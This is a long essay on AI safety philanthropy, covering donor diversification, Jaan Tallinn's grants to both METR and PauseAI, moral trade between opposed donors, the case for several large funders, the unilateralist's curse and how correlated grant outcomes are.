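Many people spread their donations because they doubt their own judgment, but doubt alone is a weak reason for a risk-neutral donor to do so. Someone who thinks METR has a 60 percent chance of being the better choice, and PauseAI a 40 percent chance, does more expected good by giving everything to METR, if the gain from choosing correctly is the same either way. When two groups look nearly equal, splitting the money makes little difference to the expected good.

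Learning which groups do the most good can be a better reason to fund several. Suppose a donor gives $20,000 a year for two years and is considering four groups. Each group has an even chance of doing either 3 units of good per $10,000 or only 1, and the donor finds out which by funding it for a year. A donor who funds one group in the first year, then keeps it or switches, can expect a total of 9 units. A donor who gives $5,000 to each group in the first year, then gives the second year's money to the best one, can expect 9.75. This modest gain depends on results being clear within a year, which they rarely are in AI safety. The donor could sometimes learn as much by reading about the groups before giving.

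Some gifts are also large relative to the recipient's budget. Another $50,000 would barely change METR's budget, but it could cover most of an independent researcher's costs for a year. A donor with a few hundred thousand dollars may soon have more than any one tiny project can use.

### Two portfolios from 2025

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US and nothing to the other tax-deductible groups he had reviewed. He left open a gift to a political group, which would have to be separate because the account that holds most of his charitable money can't fund such groups.

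Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He doesn't expect the campaign for a pause to succeed, but he doesn't expect milder regulation or alignment research to prevent extinction either, and he calls a pause the least bad plan he has heard. This reasoning is sound for choosing a single strategy, which only has to be better than the alternatives, however unlikely it is to succeed.

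He found good studies showing that nationwide peaceful protests help, but none on small protests like those PauseAI US organises. He thinks most of the small protests' value comes from a small chance that they grow enormously. PauseAI US also runs letter-writing campaigns about particular bills, and he knew of no other group doing that.

Dickens chose PauseAI US partly because it was small and no grantmaker supported it. That reason became weaker in 2026, when the Future of Life Institute recommended a $200,000 grant to the group. He also considered funding work to make AI systems treat animals well, which gets very little money. He decided against it partly because a pause would give people more time for that work too, so one donation could serve both goals.

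In *My 2025 donations (so far)*, Richard Ngo (2025) reports spreading about $460,000 across eight recipients. Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, had sold some of his shares in the company for the first time. Manifund supplied $100,000 of the total.

| Recipient | Amount | Ngo's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | $100,000 | Respects Oliver Habryka's judgment |
| Apart Research, which runs research hackathons | $100,000 | Would now give perhaps half as much |
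| Sahil, a researcher working on "live theory" | $100,000 | Has an unusually ambitious and coherent vision |
| Alignment of Complex Systems research group | $50,000 | Respects Jan Kulveit's thinking |
| Janus, who experiments with AI models' behaviour | $50,000 | Could lead to new ways of understanding AI |
| *Inference Magazine*, for a public debate | about $25,000 | Would not fund it again |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, for conferences | $20,000 | Still favours conferences on agent foundations |
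| *Palladium*, a magazine about governance | $15,000 | Does good work on a tight budget |

Ngo at first tried to give on behalf of the AI safety community. He later decided that, because he controlled so little of its money, he should back things he was unusually excited about. He most regrets the gifts he made because he thought somebody ought to fund the work. He now expects to spend most of his donation budget for the next year on research assistants for himself.

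His eight gifts are also less varied than they look, because most support unconventional research and he has little interest in the AI governance work that others fund. He gave to several people whose thinking he admires and was not trying to back opposing sides.

Jens Aslaug, who said Dickens's posts had inspired much of his giving, reported a portfolio somewhere in between. He had donated almost $30,000 over the previous year, 70 percent of it to AI policy groups. Most of that 70 percent went to Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers.

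### Letting someone else choose

Dickens reviewed the groups himself because he didn't trust anyone else enough to decide for him. In the 2026 Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving.

Major philanthropists can tell Longview's advisers which approaches they want to support. Anyone else can give to its Emerging Challenges Fund, where Longview's staff choose the strategy. The fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

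The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools donors' money, but it specialises in urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023. The fund suits donors who worry about displacement, provided they trust it to know what larger funders are about to do.

Manifund gives budgets to individual regrantors, who choose grants independently and explain them publicly. Ngo's $100,000 for Apart Research came from such a budget, which he treated as an addition to his own. A donor who favours one strategy can look for a regrantor who favours it too, which is harder with a pooled fund.

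A fund can also give a small donor a stake in many more projects. Suppose one grant in 25 is a great success. Someone who makes five grants has an 18 percent chance of backing at least one great success, while a fund that makes 100 has a 98 percent chance. The expected number of successes per dollar is the same, so a risk-neutral donor gains only if the fund chooses better. But a donor who would give up after five failures might keep giving through a fund.

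### Jaan Tallinn's investments and grants

Jaan Tallinn has backed both the companies that build advanced AI and people who want to stop them. Semafor (2023), in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, reported that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind and led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million.

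Jaan Tallinn's philanthropic priorities include liability laws for AI, certification of data centres, speed limits on development and ways to switch AI systems off. He also supports technical safety work and uses of AI that make people more capable. His donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended the following grants from Tallinn's money. The amounts include matching pledges.

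| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | $548,000 | $2,201,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | $826,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, general support | $1,607,000 | $0 |
| PauseAI Global | $0 | $1,017,000 |

In 2026 Tallinn backed both an evaluator that needs AI companies' cooperation and a movement that wants to halt their work. The same round allotted PauseAI Global another $480,000 from Moskovitz, so his money also funds a campaign for a pause, though not through Coefficient Giving.

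Tallinn pays for other kinds of lab engagement too. He has promised at least $5 million for a prize to start security inspections between leading AI companies. He also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which also drew support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". He also wanted a voice inside them. He later said on the podcast Manifold that he always stayed a small investor to avoid accelerating the companies. That is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first major round, even if other investors supplied much of the $124 million.

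By 2023 he thought the plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and other companies he had backed did not sign it. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer, but wasn't sure anyone should be doing what it did.

Tallinn has since gone further, telling the BBC in December 2026 that companies should stop training new models, according to Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026). People could keep using existing models in the meantime, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). A week earlier, Forbes.kz's *How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire* (2026, in Russian) had described how his stake in the company increased his fortune.

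### The objection to investing and Tallinn's reply

Critics ask why somebody who fears AI would invest in it. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid signalling approval of its plans and becoming biased in its favour. Another critic argued that Anthropic might have had more trouble getting started if people worried about AI had refused to support it.

Tallinn has answered that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors. Such displacement reduces the harm an investment does, just as it reduces the good a gift does. He admitted that having investors concerned about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its early staff, though he was unsure.

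He also accepted that the criticism is fair when applied to everyone in his position. Each cautious investor may be replaceable, but if all of them had refused to invest, that could have changed which companies formed and whom they hired.

He also argues that he gives more when his wealth grows, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar for safety does 3 units of good if it advances quickly and 1 if it doesn't. A dollar in savings then does 2 units of good on average. A dollar in an AI company that doubles if AI advances quickly, and becomes worthless otherwise, has the same average financial return but does 3 units of good on average, because it pays out when money is most useful.

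That advantage disappears if the owner can't sell in time. If Tallinn could sell only half of those shares before safety money stopped mattering, the investment would do 1.5 units of good per dollar, less than savings would. He has acknowledged that his policy works poorly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. When asked whether he had a plan for spending his fortune before then, Tallinn said he didn't, and that it wasn't obvious what to spend it on even if money would stop mattering in two years.

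The argument also assumes that investing itself does no harm. Tallinn doubts that the world would be obviously better if he had not invested in Anthropic. He can't test this modest defence, but it is more plausible than his original hope that investors like him could steer the companies.

### When it makes sense to fund both sides

Suppose a funder can make two grants of equal size. A single grant to lab engagement does 10 units of good, and a single grant to a campaign for a pause does 8. Making one of each does only 12 units, because each partly offsets the other. Giving both to lab engagement does 13.

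The funder should double the grant to lab engagement. A second engagement grant adds 3 units of value, while the campaign adds only 2 once engagement has its first grant. The campaign would add more on its own, but the two strategies destroy 6 units of each other's value. If they destroyed less than 5, funding both would be better.

Uncertainty doesn't change this result if the 10, 8, 12 and 13 are already expected values, but it can if the strategies work in different circumstances. Suppose there is an even chance that AI companies will heed warnings. If they do, lab engagement does 20 units of good and the campaign none. If they don't, engagement does none and the campaign does 16. The separate expected values are still 10 and 8. Suppose also that the campaign makes companies more guarded, which reduces the good engagement does by 4 units if they would otherwise have listened. Funding both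 then does 16 units of good either way, more than the expected 13 from doubling engagement.

Tallinn's grants to METR and PauseAI could fit that second case. PauseAI's campaign matters most if companies ignore METR's warnings, and those warnings would help the campaign. But Tallinn isn't certain that all his grants help. He has said that whether a project does good or harm comes up repeatedly in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's discussions. He also told the Manifold podcast that advances in safety research quickly become advances in AI capabilities.

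A small donor has less reason to copy him. Doubling a small gift does almost twice as much good, so in the first example it would do nearly 20 units of good instead of 13. Funding both sides would do only 18, even if the two sides didn't interfere with each other.

### When opposed donors can trade

Two donors on opposite sides can sometimes do better by agreeing to fund something else. The philosopher Toby Ord described such agreements in *Moral Trade* (2015). In a moral trade, people with different moral views make a deal that each thinks makes the world better. For example, someone who cares most about animals might agree to donate to fight poverty if someone who cares most about poverty gives up meat.

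Suppose one donor plans to give $100,000 to lab engagement and another plans to give the same amount to a campaign for a pause. Each thinks their own gift would do 10 units of good and the other's would do 8 units of harm. Both think $100,000 for a third project would do 4 units of good. The table shows the total value of both gifts as one of the donors would judge it.

| This donor's choice | The other donor funds their own side | The other donor funds the third project |
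| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund own side | 2 | 14 |
| Fund the third project | −4 | 8 |

If both donors move their money, each sees the total rise from 2 units to 8, even though each thinks the third project is less than half as good as their own favourite. As with the two recommenders in the S-process example, neither would move alone. Each would also prefer to break the agreement once the other had kept it, so they need a way to make both payments at once or to check that both were made.

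Ord pointed out that each donor must trust the other to make the agreed payment and must also believe that the other really would have funded the opposing side. Otherwise a donor could threaten to support a campaign just to be talked out of it. A long public record of grants makes such a bluff harder.

Supporters of METR and PauseAI disagree more about facts than about morality, but the same trade can work because it requires only that they value the projects differently. They can also look for evidence that would change one side's mind, an option that people with different values often lack.

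TamperSec is a plausible third project. It develops hardware security that could help verify what AI developers are doing. Evaluators could use it to check companies' claims, and governments could use it to enforce a pause. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $274,000 for TamperSec from Tallinn and $324,000 from Moskovitz. Together, these amounts were less than half of what the two men's money was to provide for PauseAI Global.

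## The case for several large, independent funders

METR and PauseAI both get money from Tallinn because he is willing to fund strategies that conflict. If he stopped doing that, one of them would need another donor. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, thinks a field shouldn't rely on one funder to do all the hedging. In July 2026 he argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one funder twice its size.

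Suppose 20 projects deserve money and each funder recognises half of them. Doubling one funder's budget wouldn't help it recognise the other 10. Two funders who judge independently would recognise about 15 between them, although both would pick about 5 of those and would have to agree on who pays for them.

Lewars discloses that he has an interest in the answer and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm whose clients increasingly come from tech and AI, and he runs a small global health fund that he would like to grow from $3 million a year to at least $50 million. He also wants Coefficient Giving to keep its present size and gain peers.

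### Five problems with one dominant funder

Lewars's first worry is that one programme officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a grantee survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. A group that asks this may drop an unusual strategy before any funder has turned it down.

A second funder doesn't always make a grantee safer. Suppose each funder has a 20 percent chance of dropping the group in a given year. With one funder, the group has a 20 percent chance of losing its whole budget. With two that each pay half and decide independently, that chance falls to 4 percent, but the chance of losing at least half the budget rises to 36 percent. A group that can't survive on half its budget is worse off with two funders, unless the remaining one can cover the gap.

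The second problem is blind spots. Lewars thinks smart people hedge better in separate organisations than in one office, and he wants some funders to back the less favoured option when a judgement is close to 60:40. A single funder can try to get this variety internally. Coefficient Giving funds people who disagree with it, and the S-process gives each recommender money to direct. But the donor can end these arrangements, while a funder with its own money can act on its disagreement without anyone's permission.

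Separate funders have another advantage when strategies conflict, because an AI company has less reason to distrust METR if METR's funder isn't also paying for protests against the company. But separate funders may ignore the damage their grants do to each other. In the earlier example, a single funder would double lab engagement, which did 13 units of good, while two funders who each backed their own favourite would end up funding both sides, which did 12.

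Third, a scandal or financial loss at Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, would hurt most of the field at once. Lewars points to the damage done when the much smaller FTX Foundation collapsed.

Fourth, one organisation is unlikely to be good at every size of grant. A $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant need different timetables, checks and tolerance for failure. Lewars takes his main example from global health, where small charities wait a long time for GiveWell to evaluate them. AI safety has more funders for small grants. Manifund can pay out a grant within days, BlueDot specialises in fast grants to new projects, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. The gap in AI safety is more likely to be in large grants, when a successful small group needs tens of millions of dollars.

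The fifth problem is monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Sellers make what that buyer wants, and grantees likewise propose what the main funder is likely to pay for. This matters more now that Coefficient Giving designs projects itself and recruits founders for them. A strategy that appeals to nobody on its staff may never become an organisation, in which case it won't appear on any list of rejected applications.

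### Whether another funder could take over

Lewars proposes measuring concentration by whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one stopped giving, which is a better test than counting funders. He believes that nobody could replace Coefficient Giving as majority funder for many of its grantees.

Resolution fails this test for now. Coefficient Giving is its only funder, and the $160 million grant is more than either Macroscopic or Astralis expects to give in total in 2026. Redwood comes closer to passing. Its grant averages more than $35 million a year, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. To replace that money, Longview would have needed more than half of what it directed to AI safety in 2025, but would need less than a fifth of its 2026 total.

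The test gives a different result for campaigners. Dozens of donors could afford to replace the roughly $1.5 million that PauseAI Global was due to get from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026, but very few would want to. A new billion-dollar foundation would make Redwood's funding much more secure, but it wouldn't help PauseAI if the foundation's staff disliked public campaigns. PauseAI would benefit more from a single donor who favored such campaigns and had $2 million a year to give. The case for independent funders therefore applies to all grantees, but those funders need to be large mainly to support expensive ones.

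### What a second Coefficient Giving would cost

The best argument for giving more to Coefficient Giving is that its staff have built up contacts, private information and experience since 2015. A new foundation would have to develop these itself, and would probably make worse grants in the meantime. Lewars concedes this, but sees it as a short-term loss for a long-term gain. That reasoning is less persuasive to people who think the decisive years for AI are 2027 and 2028.

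Experienced grantmakers are also scarce. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. A new foundation that hired ten of them would take between a sixth and a third of the supply, and other organizations would lose much of the expertise it gained. The new hires would also bring habits and opinions formed in their old jobs.

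Lewars answers that a foundation can hire people from outside effective altruism, and notes that about 260,000 aid professionals recently lost their jobs. Many of them must know how to run a grant programme, but fewer will know how to judge a proposal for AI control. This answer is therefore stronger for malaria funding than for AI safety funding.

Two funders may also pay for the same thing without realising it, or spend a lot of time making sure they don't. Lightcone Commons reduces this problem by showing donors one another's plans, but most large grants are made outside it.

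Lewars, however, doubts that an incumbent can grow fast enough to use the money that is coming. His rule of thumb is that a large grantmaker can at most double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving seems to be breaking that rule, since it should give about twice as much to GiveWell and AI safety alone in 2026 as it gave to all causes in 2025. But committing money is easier than finding good uses for it, and GiveWell now has to spend a sum about as large as all the grants it expected to make in 2026. If Coefficient Giving keeps growing like this, the field will become even more concentrated.

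Warren Buffett faced a similar choice in 2006, when he promised most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own. People admired him for avoiding duplicated overheads. Lewars considers it a missed chance to create a second foundation of similar size, and notes that Buffett has since dropped the Gates Foundation from his estate plans. Buffett's change of mind doesn't show that his own foundation would have made better grants.

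### The unilateralist's curse

Adding funders also makes it more likely that somebody will pay for a project that does harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead alone. If each judges the project independently, whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic person. In one of their examples, many people could have released European rabbits in Australia, and Thomas Austin, who thought it harmless, released a couple of dozen in 1859.

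Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

Suppose each funder has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that none of *n* independent funders makes this mistake is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If each funder also has a 50 percent chance of missing a particular good project, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5ⁿ.

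| Independent funders | At least one backs the harmful project | All miss the good project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.1% |

The first few funders add a lot of good and a little harm. After that, one of them has almost certainly found the good project, and each new funder mostly adds another chance that someone funds the harmful one. If the harmful project does as much harm as the good one does good, four funders is the best number, and even ten are better than one. If the harm is more than about five times the good, a single funder is best.

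This matters for AI safety because some projects could easily do more than five times as much harm as a typical good grant does good, for example by speeding up dangerous research or turning a government against safety work for a decade. For most grants, though, the worst likely result is that the money achieves nothing, so the curse hardly matters.

Bostrom and colleagues use a more general model, in which each person's estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error. If the project does 1 unit of harm and errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 50 percent. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The curse arises solely because the person with the highest estimate determines whether the project happens.

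The number of people who can decide alone matters more than the number of foundations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in 2025. If each had a 5 percent chance of backing a given harmful project, and nobody talked them out of it, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one would back it. Tallinn therefore already accepts much of this risk within one fund in exchange for finding projects that a committee would miss.

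Lewars takes the danger seriously, particularly in AI safety, but expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, which he considers much safer than a hundred. At the 5 percent error rate, there is still a 54 percent chance that at least one of fifteen independent funders backs the harmful project, so his reassurance depends on the number staying close to three or four, or on the funders talking to one another.

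He also says that a lone funder can make a harmful decision and that nobody can talk it out of one. The first claim is plainly true. Coefficient Giving paid for a charity to buy Wytham Abbey, a historic building meant for conferences, for £14.9 million in 2022, and the charity sold it for £6 million in 2025. Lewars objects that the person who assessed the grant sat on the charity's board. But a second funder could only have argued against the purchase, not stopped it. Additional funders can support good projects that the first one rejects, but they can't block bad ones that it accepts.

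### Keeping the variety without the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position reduce how often they act alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

When there are only a few funders, the most natural remedy is for them to share their evidence and reasoning before they decide. They may still disagree afterwards, and some information is too sensitive to share.

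Funders can also discount their own optimism without talking to anyone, by asking what they should believe about a project if every other funder had looked at it and said no. In one version of the model, project values and funders' errors both have a standard deviation of 1 unit. With two funders, each should back only projects that seem at least 0.54 units better than doing nothing. With four, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

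The remaining option is for people to keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. One of the paper's remedies lets the tallest person decide, although Lewars claims that none of them puts a single decision-maker in charge. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that this rule would remove the bias, but they dislike it because the tallest person's mistakes would go unchecked and hardly anyone would accept it. A dominant funder is better qualified than someone chosen by height, but its mistakes would also go unchecked.

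Majority voting would be a bad rule for funders who want variety. If two of three funders must approve, the chance of backing the harmful project falls from 14 percent to 0.7 percent. But the chance of missing the good project rises from 12.5 percent to 50 percent, the same as with one funder.

A milder rule does better. Suppose there are five funders, and any project that could do serious harm needs support from at least two of them. The chance of funding the harmful project is then 2.3 percent and the chance of missing the good one is 19 percent, both lower than with a single funder. This result requires the five to judge independently. If they all copy one another, the chances return to 5 percent and 50 percent, however many funders there are.

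The curse also works in reverse when any one person can stop a project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. In grantmaking, this happens when a project is too expensive for one funder. If it needs money from all three funders and each has a 50 percent chance of missing its value, it goes ahead only 12.5 percent of the time. Splitting a large fortune into small ones could therefore make something like Resolution harder to start.

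Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse needs correcting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up a concession in the original paper that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have been outvoted by the officials with access to them.

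Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. In AI safety, if grantees already avoid ideas that Coefficient Giving might dislike, the field may have too little unilateral action, and a norm of conformity would make this worse. But if one group of funders pays for a race to build something and another pays to stop it, the result could be what the paper calls a costly tug-of-war.

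### Who decides at the new funders

Lewars says only three potential donors are rich enough to match Good Ventures: the OpenAI Foundation, the Anthropic co-founders and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. He also hopes mid-sized funders such as Longview will grow. These funders differ a good deal in who makes the decisions.

Longview more than doubled the money it directed between 2024 and 2025. Manifund counted 13 people working on AI safety at Longview in mid-2026, compared with about 70 at Coefficient Giving. Longview mostly recommends grants to donors, who can refuse its advice. Its staff have more control over the private fund described in *Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund*, which gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months. The fund pays for advocacy and communications as well as research.

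Longview isn't entirely independent of Coefficient Giving, which recommended about $15.2 million for Longview's operating costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024). Longview directs other people's money, but a dispute with Coefficient Giving could still put Longview's salaries at risk. Having more funders is supposed to reduce this kind of dependence.

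The OpenAI Foundation doesn't need Coefficient Giving's money. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and OpenAI, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that the foundation would support independent testing of AI models, stronger industry standards and basic safety research, as well as biosecurity and work on AI's effects on children. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme that covers AI safety. For its life sciences programme, the foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants, so even the richest newcomer is hiring from the same pool of people.

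The foundation formally controls OpenAI because it can appoint and replace the company's directors. But Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported that all but one of the foundation's directors also had a vote on the company's board, including Altman, who runs the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a safety researcher. The foundation also had no executive director in June 2026, which left decisions largely to the foundation's board.

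These people can make decisions that Coefficient Giving would not, so they are independent in one sense. But they are badly placed to fund anyone who wants OpenAI to stop training models. Even a grant for testing could cause trouble if it went to a group like METR, which turns down money from AI companies and might not see the foundation as separate enough from OpenAI.

Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a wholly owned company that starts with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund could make large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps to help workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic intends to keep most of its safety research inside the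 company, and it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. So the fund may do little for AI safety nonprofits, and it can't pay for much of PauseAI's work.

Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that by late November Anthropic had not disclosed who would govern the fund or when it would start paying out. The stake was then worth about $74 billion.

The co-founders' personal fortunes are more likely to produce the variety Lewars wants. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would be worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's initial share sale, or an average of $16 billion each. A founder who gave away 5 percent of that every year would spend $800 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, though the founder would presumably divide it among several causes. If a grantmaker can handle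 $30 million to $100 million a year, as Coefficient Giving hopes its new ones will, each founder would need 8 to 27 of them.

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that the founders might give through private foundations, existing charities or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for later gifts. They can't sell most of their shares for months, and some restrictions could last until November 2027. The seven founders might each create a separate foundation, or they might all hire the same advisers and act as a single funder.

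Anthropic's donors also have similar starting points. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the company's founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, and that Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation programme, so there will be many smaller donors too, but they may seek advice from the same few funds.

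The founders would keep a role in the company even if they gave the shares away. A special share gives them a combined 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua found that a founder can give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. A founder could therefore pay for a campaign to halt frontier AI while still helping to run one of the companies the campaign would have to halt.

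## Whether a few donors' judgments tie the bets together

A new foundation adds little variety if its staff believe what Coefficient Giving's staff believe. A long list of grantees may add little too, because grants to METR, Redwood and a dozen policy groups could all depend on one opinion that a few donors share. How much this should worry a donor depends on what it takes to make AI safe.

### When it matters that grants fail together

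Sometimes the benefits of grants add up. A project that prevents an engineered pandemic and one that prevents a huge cyberattack each protect their own potential victims, so a risk-neutral donor can add the expected benefits and ignore whether the two projects tend to succeed together.

Correlation matters much more when several strategies aim to prevent the same catastrophe and one success is enough. Suppose a donor funds four such strategies, each with a 20 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 59 percent. If all four either work or fail together, that chance is only 20 percent, even though the expected number of successes is still 0.8.

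Real strategies probably lie between these extremes. In the table below, a shared problem might defeat all four strategies, and if it doesn't, they succeed or fail independently. Each strategy's overall chance of working stays at 20 percent.

| Chance of a shared problem | At least one strategy works | Correlation | Effective number of bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 59% | 0 | 4 |
| 25% | 53% | 0.08 | 3.2 |
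| 60% | 38% | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 20% | 1 | 1 |

A one-in-four chance of a disaster that ruins every grantee, such as a scandal, lowers the donor's chance of success by only 6 percentage points. The drop is much larger when all four strategies depend on an assumption that is probably wrong.

The last column gives the number of independent bets that would steady the average result as much as the actual ones do. If *n* bets have the same variance *v* and an average correlation of *r*, their average has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent bets has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

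*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten bets with an average correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent bets. Doubling the number of bets to twenty raises this only to 3.0, and no number of bets can raise it above 3.3. Halving the correlation while keeping ten bets raises it to 4.3. A donor who already has ten similar grantees should look for one that could succeed even if the others fail, even if it is a somewhat worse bet by itself.

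The advice reverses if every part of a plan has to work. Suppose safety requires a clear warning, a technical fix, a company willing to use it and a government able to check, each with a 20 percent chance. If these are independent, the chance of getting all four is 0.16 percent. If they all happen or all fail together, it is 20 percent. A donor with such a plan should want the grants to depend on the same assumptions, because a technical fix designed for one future is no use if the government has prepared for a different one. METR's work partly fits this case, since a warning does nothing unless somebody can act on it.

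### How concentrated the money is

Similarly, the effective number of funders is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. Four equal funders give an effective number of four, but if one funder provides nearly all the money, the number is only slightly above one, no matter how many small funders there are.

In Manifund's figures for 2025, the squares of the funders' shares add up to 0.54, and Coefficient Giving's 72 percent share accounts for 0.52 of that. Dividing 1 by the total gives an effective number of funders of about 1.9. The figures expected for 2026 give about 3.0, which would be a real improvement for one year, but the number depends on who counts as a separate funder. It falls to 2.9 if Moskovitz's $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round is counted with Coefficient Giving's money.

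Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation makes a bigger difference, lowering the effective number to 2.4. Its $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by the start of November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalising. PauseAI should probably use the lower number, since the OpenAI Foundation is unlikely to fund a campaign to stop OpenAI.

These numbers measure who provides the money, which can differ from whose judgment directs it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected to move $1 billion from Good Ventures alone into AI in 2026, and to direct more from dozens of other funders. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving's advice adds to the number of funders without adding an independent opinion.

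Funder counts also don't measure whether grants will fail together. Two equal-sized foundations that copy each other's choices count as two funders but make only one set of bets. Tallinn counts as one funder, but he funds both METR and PauseAI, which could succeed in quite different circumstances.

### What the grant records can show

Nobody has measured how closely the outcomes of AI safety grants are correlated, and past results would be of little help in doing so. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that extinction can happen only once, so donors have few or no cases to learn from. Environmental donors can at least test water quality. The evidence on correlation between AI safety grants is therefore about whether funders think alike, which is only part of what makes grants fail together.

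One approach is to compare funders' lists of grantees. Manifund launched Trace, a public database of AI safety grants, in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database automatically gathers grants from published lists and adds rough, labeled estimates where funders report no figures. By November it listed more than 4,900 grants, worth a total of $3.5 billion, from over 800 funders.

Anyone can download the data and count the grantees that two funders share, but that count has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two funders each chose 100 of 400 groups at random, they would share about 25. Sharing 60 would suggest similar judgment, though it could also mean both had recognised the best groups. No one seems to have published such a comparison for AI safety.

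The records also have large gaps. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, but it itemises only 9 percent of that. Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out the Resolution grant. Some overlap also results from grantees trying to depend less on one funder. A grantee that refuses to take most of its money from Coefficient Giving has to find other funders, and each one increases the overlap.

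The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes better evidence for 2025, because it breaks down each of its 88 recommendations by track. Only 9 projects had money from all three groups of human recommenders, while 46 had money from two and 33 from one. The amounts from the Main and Freedom Tracks have a correlation of about 0.03, so the amount a project got from one track barely predicts what it got from the other.

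The recommenders probably agreed more than the figure of nine projects out of 88 suggests. When one recommender funds a project, the next dollar becomes less valuable to the others, so a recommender may give a project nothing because someone else has already funded it. The list also omits every project that all the tracks turned down, and those rejections are a kind of agreement. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that one donor's money must follow one opinion.

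The 2026 round relied somewhat more on pooled opinion. The Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's scores, accounted for $10.4 million of the $63.1 million, about a sixth, up from a tenth the year before.

### Shared staff, grantees and gatekeepers

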